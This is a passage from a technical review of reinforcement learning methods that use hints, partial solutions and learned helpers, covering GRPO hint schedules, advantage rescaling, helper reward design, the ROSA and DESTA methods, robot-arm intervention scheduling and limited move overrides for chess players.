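Withdrawing hints on a fixed schedule can also fail. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, found that the randomness of their model's output fell early in training and then rose sharply as the hints shrank. They took this to mean that the model had memorised surface patterns from the hints. Their method sets the length of each hint according to how often the model fails the problem without one, up to 20% of the solution. If the model succeeds in a quarter of its attempts without a hint, the hint is about 15% of the solution, plus or minus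 a random amount.

*Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to recommend products, instead chooses the shortest useful hint before reinforcement learning begins and keeps it fixed, arguing that continually adjusting the hint makes the training objective drift. A fixed hint can work if it is short enough, but Li and colleagues' result shows that keeping a long one is risky.

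### Mixing hinted and plain prompts

Qu and colleagues keep their partial solutions fixed but include every hard problem twice, once with the partial solution and once without. The version without it gives no signal at first. Once practice with the partial solution leads the model to occasionally solve the problem without it, GRPO can reinforce that success directly.

The training problems were ones that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, and each hint was the shortest partial solution that led to at least one success. After training with hints, the model solved 42.5% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts without hints, compared with 32.9% after training without hints. Hints raised the success rate per attempt less, from 13.6% to 15.5%. When the training mixture included 1,000 easy problems, hints raised that rate from 2.2% to 14.0%, which prevented most of the drop caused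 by the easy problems.

Mixing hinted and plain attempts can do harm if the program compares them in the same group. Suppose four plain attempts fail and three of four hinted attempts succeed. If the plain attempts were compared only with each other, each would have an advantage of 0. In the combined group, each has an advantage of −0.77, so the update discourages everything the model tried without a hint and offers no better plain attempt to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues combined the groups this way, the reward for hinted attempts kept rising while the reward for plain ones collapsed.

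Their remedy still combines the groups but rescales the advantages. It multiplies a success's advantage by the overall success rate divided by the success rate for that kind of attempt, plain or hinted. It multiplies a failure's advantage by the inverse of that ratio. Suppose one of four plain attempts and three of four hinted attempts succeed. Before rescaling, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. After rescaling, the plain success gets 2 and a hinted success 0.67, while a plain failure gets −0.5 and the hinted failure −1.5. If all the plain attempts fail, their advantages return to 0.

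### Scores without hints

Each row below compares ordinary GRPO with a method that uses hints during training. No model received hints during testing. The scores are averages over several tests, except in Qu and colleagues' row, where they come from a single contest, the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The tests differ between rows.

| Experiment | Model | GRPO without hints | With hints |
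|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Nemotron-1.5B | 60.4% | 63.3% |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 31.0% | 37.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 58.6% |

The gains are consistent but mostly 2 or 3 points, and some of them may come from extra computation. Xia and colleagues' method takes 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO, and they compare the methods after the same number of steps. They also report each run's best checkpoint on the test problems, which tends to inflate scores.

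Methods often do worse when other researchers test them. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) gives increasingly concrete hints after the model fails, and reports that many problems that first needed hints later did not. Xia and colleagues describe it as an improvement over GRPO, but in their results it scored slightly lower than GRPO on the mathematics tests with both models.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) adds a stronger model's complete solution, rather than a hint, to the learner's group of attempts. It reports gains of 3.6 to 8 points over ordinary reinforcement learning with three models. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which each group has seven of the learner's own attempts and one outside solution. If only the outside solution is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the learner's attempts gets −0.38, so the learner has only the outside solution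 to imitate. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3.2-3B scored 14.7% after training with this method, below the 17.8% it scored before training. They suggest that the outside solutions were too different from the small model's own.

Zhang and colleagues found the largest losses. They used four earlier methods, all relying on hints or outside solutions, to train a model that reads images and text. Without hints, the model averaged between 25.6% and 51.8%, depending on the method, compared with 56.5% for ordinary GRPO. Their solutions were much longer than those the methods were designed for, and some runs crashed, so the comparison may make the methods look worse than they are. But with two of the methods, the model had earned average rewards above 0.9 during training, when it could see the hints.

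## Helpers that learn when to step in

A helper can also learn from a reward of its own. Xia and colleagues' hint writer did, and changing its reward changed its hints. Unlike a fixed schedule, a learned helper can adapt to the learner's progress, but it will promote that progress only if its own reward depends on it.

### What to reward the helper for

The obvious choice is the assisted return. For the ledge robot, this choice goes wrong:

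| What the helper does in training | What the robot learns | Assisted return | Unassisted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every slip | Take the ledge | 10 | 1 |
| Never catches the robot | Take the road | 6 | 6 |

A helper rewarded with the robot's assisted return keeps catching the robot, because catching yields 10 and letting it learn the road yields 6. A penalty for each catch changes this only if it is above about 13.3. A helper rewarded with the robot's unassisted return, or with the improvement in that return, lets the robot learn the road. If the robot first chose between the routes at random, its unassisted return was 3.5. Catching the robot lowers that return by 2.5, and staying out of the way raises it by 2.5.

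*Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) shows this kind of dependence in a simple game where two learners advised each other. When advisers earned the task reward that followed their advice, the learners' return rose while they were being advised, but they then did poorly by themselves. The advisers had always recommended the best action, so the learners never explored the others.

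*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an adviser whose reward is the value its advice adds, or zero when it stays silent. This reward also gives the adviser little reason to teach. If the robot intends to take the ledge, advice to take the road adds 5. The adviser can earn that 5 on every trip until the robot learns to take the road on its own, and earns nothing after that.

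The learners' progress is a better target, but it is hard to measure. Omidshafiei and colleagues rewarded advisers for the change in the learners' actual return after each piece of advice. In a game where two learners had to reach opposite ends of a hallway, the final score was 0.25, compared with 0.56 without advice. The researchers attribute this to noisy measurements. A cruder reward, 1 whenever the learner's own value estimate was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, raised the score to 0.77.

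In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) instead judged the helper once per learner. The helper chose a sequence of rescues and when to move from one to the next. Its reward was the learner's return after training, measured in the original task without rescues.

In a game about crossing a frozen lake, one type of rescue moved the learner back a single step. Learners rescued this way found the goal but then stopped improving, because mistakes were too easy to recover from. Another type sent learners back to the start, and they never explored far enough to reach the goal. The helper learned to begin with the first type and switch to the second. On a simulated moon lander, learners trained with a helper that had itself been trained later landed successfully alone 88.4% of the time, after an average of 1.6 failures in training. Learners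 without a helper reached 90.1%, but after about 1,229 failures.

The drawback is that the helper has to practise on many learners, 30 in the frozen-lake game. But the moon lander's schedule also worked for learners with noisy sensors or a smaller network, so a designer may not have to repeat the practice for every new learner.

A helper's reward can also benefit from shaping. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) give a helper −1 per stage until the learner reaches a target score, and add the change in the learner's score at each stage. They argue that this is potential-based shaping and so preserves the helper's best policy. However, the theorem behind that claim requires the potential to be zero at the end, and here it is the learner's final score.

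Suppose the target is 80 and the learner starts at 0. One teaching method brings the learner to 81 in 10 stages, and another brings it to 95 in 12. The first method scores higher under the original reward (−10 against −12), but the second scores higher under the shaped reward (83 against 71). The designer may prefer the second result, but it comes from a different objective.

The assisted return is a reasonable reward for the helper when the agent receiving help has stopped learning. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) describes a helper that decides whether to open a shortcut through a wall for a program that walks to one of four goals. The helper earns the walker's reward minus a penalty for opening the wall. Its average return was −4.82 when it saw only the current layout and −4.66 when it first watched the start of four unassisted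 walks. The best possible return was −4.47. Watching the unassisted walks helped because they revealed which goal the walker was heading for.

### A helper that chooses the shaping rewards

Some helpers learn to set rewards. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a teacher adjusts the weights of several bonuses and earns a reward that depends on the student's performance in the task. Weighted bonuses can still change which policy is best. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, avoid this in theory with a method called ROSA. At each step t, the helper chooses a number aₜ, and the learner receives the shaping reward

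Fₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁/γ

This is the ordinary potential-based reward for the previous step, paid one step late and divided by γ to make up for the delay. The helper can also switch shaping on and off. If shaping runs from step m to step n, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γⁿaₙ − γᵐ⁻¹aₘ₋₁

All the terms in between cancel. For the total to be zero, the helper's number must be zero just before the first payment and at the last one. Mguni and colleagues set it to zero at every step where shaping switches on or off. The start term also disappears if the number counts as zero while shaping is off. Here is an example with γ = 0.9:

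| Steps since switching on | Helper's number | Shaping reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.648 |
| 3 (switching off) | 0 | −2 | −1.458 |

The last column sums to zero only because the learner still receives the −2 when shaping switches off. Without that final reward, it would keep 1.458 each time and could gain more by triggering the shaping repeatedly. The paper's definition of the switch, read literally, omits this reward, but its proof includes it.

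The published pseudocode departs further from the proof. It doesn't set the helper's numbers to zero at the ends. The listed settings use a discount factor of 0.95 in the shaping formula but 0.99 for the task's rewards, so even the middle terms don't fully cancel. The program also standardises rewards and clips them to between −1 and 1, which can shrink a large final penalty. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised version of ROSA that differs somewhat from the program used in the experiments.

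The helper receives the learner's total reward, plus a bonus when the learner reaches rarely visited states, minus a fixed penalty each time the helper activates shaping. When the shaping rewards cancel, the learner's total reward is just the task return. Mguni and colleagues use this to prove that the helper's best policy maximises the task return, but their proof treats the total activation penalty as a constant. That total depends on how often the helper activates shaping, so a helper may skip useful shaping if the gain is too small.

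This cost also gives the helper a reason to stop shaping. Once the learner has found the best policy and the bonus for new states has faded, shaping can't raise the task return further, so the helper does best by leaving it off.

In a maze with an easy goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, the helper learned to place rewards along the path to the better goal. ROSA clearly beat the other methods on a pole-balancing task and the video game Gravitar, and roughly matched the best of them on Solaris and Super Mario. Without the switch, the learner in a maze needed almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5. The activation cost worked well only between about 0.01 and 0.1, and designers have to find a suitable value for each task.

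ROSA's helper never changes the transitions, so if the shaping rewards cancel exactly, a policy that is best with the helper is also best without it.

### A helper that takes control for safety

The same group's safety method, *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023), does change what happens after the learner chooses an action, because a helper agent sees each proposed action and can replace it. The helper minimises safety violations plus a fixed cost c for each intervention, and it stays in place after training. The learner maximises the task reward, including any reward it collects while the helper is in control.

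This division lets the helper protect the learner without weighing safety against task reward. In a test with several routes to a goal, DESTA learned the shortest safe route, while the other methods crossed an unsafe zone. DESTA can also add a safety helper to an existing policy, such as a route planner that does not account for danger.

But neither agent is rewarded for making the learner safe without help. Suppose the helper can turn the robot back to the road, and counts a fall from the ledge as a violation of 1. If a trip along the ledge has an expected violation of 0.3, the helper turns the robot back every time when the charge c is below 0.3. The robot then has no reason to stop proposing the ledge, as with any safety filter that always turns it back. If c is above 0.3, the helper lets the robot take the ledge and sometimes fall. The charge makes the helper more selective, but it doesn't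 penalise the learner for needing help, as a charge on the learner would.

### Testing the learner while helping it

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) combine a learned helper with regular periods in which the learner has to act alone. They trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. They built on HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. They kept HIL-SERL's learning objective and update rule.

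The helper is a scheduler that gives control to one of three policies for a short turn. The first is the learner's own. The second, trajectory correction, steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration. The third, CodePolicy, carries out a sequence of programmed movements for the task, using estimates of where the objects are. A person can still take over in an emergency. After each turn, the scheduler receives

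task reward during the turn − charge for using a program − charge for the length of the turn

The first charge is zero when the learner has control. The scheduler learns which policy to choose with a variant of Q-learning.

Because this reward is the assisted return minus penalties, the scheduler could learn to use help permanently. If CodePolicy looks reliable early on, the scheduler may stop choosing the learner and never detect the learner's improvement. Lin and colleagues therefore test the learner at regular intervals by putting it in control for a set number of steps. The learner passes if it completes the task or makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. Several passes in a row lengthen the next test, while straying too far or a safety failure shortens it.

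The test results don't enter any reward, but the scheduler learns from what happened during the tests. This keeps its estimates current without changing its objective. Suppose success is worth 1, CodePolicy succeeds 95% of the time and the learner 88%. Ignoring the time penalty, the scheduler will keep choosing CodePolicy if the penalty for using it is less than 0.07, however accurately the tests measure the learner.

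| Method | Average success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL derives its guidance from a single demonstration. Before training on the task begins, the helper in *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor, learns when to step in, and it then stays fixed. With 60 test episodes on each of five tasks, the new method succeeded in 18 more of the 300 episodes than HIL-SERL did. It had the highest success rate on four tasks but did worse than UniIntervene at wiping a whiteboard.

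The drop in human control is much larger, but the method mostly replaced human help with automated help. Programs and people together controlled 56.04% of the training steps, slightly more than the share people controlled under HIL-SERL.

On the task of moving a ring, the scheduler gradually gave the learner more control, from 35.78% to 90.51%, as the learner's success rate when tested alone rose from 0 to 88.33%. The finished policy could therefore complete most attempts without the scheduler.

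Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the system on two tasks:

| Training method | Ring transfer | Towel folding |
|---|---|---|
| No scheduler or human help | 0% | 0% |
| Without CodePolicy | 0% | 0% |
| Without trajectory correction | 50% | 47% |
| Random choice with fixed probabilities | 75% | 80% |
| Full method | 88.33% | 85% |

Without CodePolicy, the learner had almost no successes to learn from. The zeros show that it needed help to get started, not that it depended on help after training.

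The version with fixed probabilities is a better test of whether the learner depends on the programs. When all three policies were available, the learner had only a 30% chance of being chosen, and this chance never rose as the learner improved. The learner still reached 75% and 80%. One likely reason is that the programs move the same arm with the same actions, and the learner trains on those actions, so it can learn to make the corrections itself.

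Every version with a scheduler kept the forced tests, so the experiments don't show how much the tests contributed. Even with fixed probabilities, the learner practiced alone for periods that could grow longer as it improved. Separating the effect of the tests from that of the scheduler would require a version without the tests.

### Limited overrides for chess players

A helper can also compare stepping in with what would happen if it didn't. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor for coding agents to judge whether intervening would work better than letting the agent recover by itself. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison to people playing chess.

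Their helper can replace a player's move, but only on a limited fraction of moves. The gain from replacing it with move a in position s is

gain = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the player's expected result after the new move, and V is the expected result without an override. In both cases, the player makes all the later moves. If the helper can override only once, the best choice is the move with the highest Q, which may differ from a chess engine's choice. For example, an engine might suggest a sacrifice that wins with perfect play, but if this player would win only 40% of the time after it, a simpler move that gives the player a 60% chance of winning is better.

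Narayanan and colleagues estimated Q and V with a model trained on 256 million positions from human games. To allow several overrides, they used the same gains as an approximation and intervened whenever the gain exceeded a threshold. In simulated games, this beat the engine's moves for weak players (rated 800) with up to half their moves overridden. For strong players (rated 2400), the advantage disappeared when more than about 5% of moves were overridden. Q is based on the assumption that the player makes the later moves, which becomes less accurate as overrides increase.

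They then tested single overrides with 20 people in 600 games. For players rated below 2000, the helper's moves led to significantly better results than the engine's moves or the moves the players were expected to make. For the strongest players, the helper's moves did about as well as the engine's. The researchers had chosen positions where they predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points, so the gains would be much smaller in ordinary positions. At random positions in the simulations, the advantage over the engine was just over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400.

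Narayanan and colleagues measured only how players did with help and left the effect on players' skills to future work. Choosing moves that suit a player's current weaknesses may win more games but give the player less practice at overcoming those weaknesses. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) warns that repeated, overly direct help could make people dependent on AI for reasoning, but its experiments used language models in place of students. A chess study could test for these effects by having people play without overrides before and after a period of help.
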